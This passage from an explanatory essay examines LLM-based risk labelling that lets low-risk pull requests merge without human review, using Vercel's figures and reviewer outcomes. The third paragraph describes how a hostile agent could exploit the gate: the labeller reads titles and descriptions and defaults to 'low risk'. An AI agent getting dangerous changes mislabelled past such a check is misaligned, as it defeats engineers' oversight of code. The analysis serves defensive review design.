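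Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* offers a better comparison. A language model labels each pull request as high or low risk, and low-risk ones can merge without human review. None of the 671 that skipped review were reverted, compared with 2 of the 513 low-risk ones that a person reviewed. The difference could easily be chance, and counting reverts misses problems that nobody noticed.

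The change also made human review more useful. Reviewers' workload fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and the share of reviews of high-risk changes that raised a security concern rose from 6% to 27%. But human review was still a weak point, as in the invented example. The one change that caused an incident and had to be rolled back had been labelled high risk by the model and approved by a person.

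Vercel's sorting would be less reliable with a hostile agent. The model reads the title and description as well as the code, and it chooses "low risk" if it finds no evidence of danger. It labelled 93% of changes affecting data integrity as high risk, so about one in fourteen could have skipped review. Two fixed rules override the model and require a person to review any change to 100 or more files or to specially protected parts of the code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends reviewing the sorting decisions separately to catch dangerous changes that were mislabelled.

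Skipping review may also make people worse at the reviews that remain. Adams and colleagues point out that engineers learn about each other's code by reviewing it, and may learn less this way as automation spreads. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code and that nobody at Anthropic keeps a complete mental model of the program. A reviewer who sees only the occasional difficult change may be fresher, but may also know too little about the surrounding code to see what is wrong with the change.
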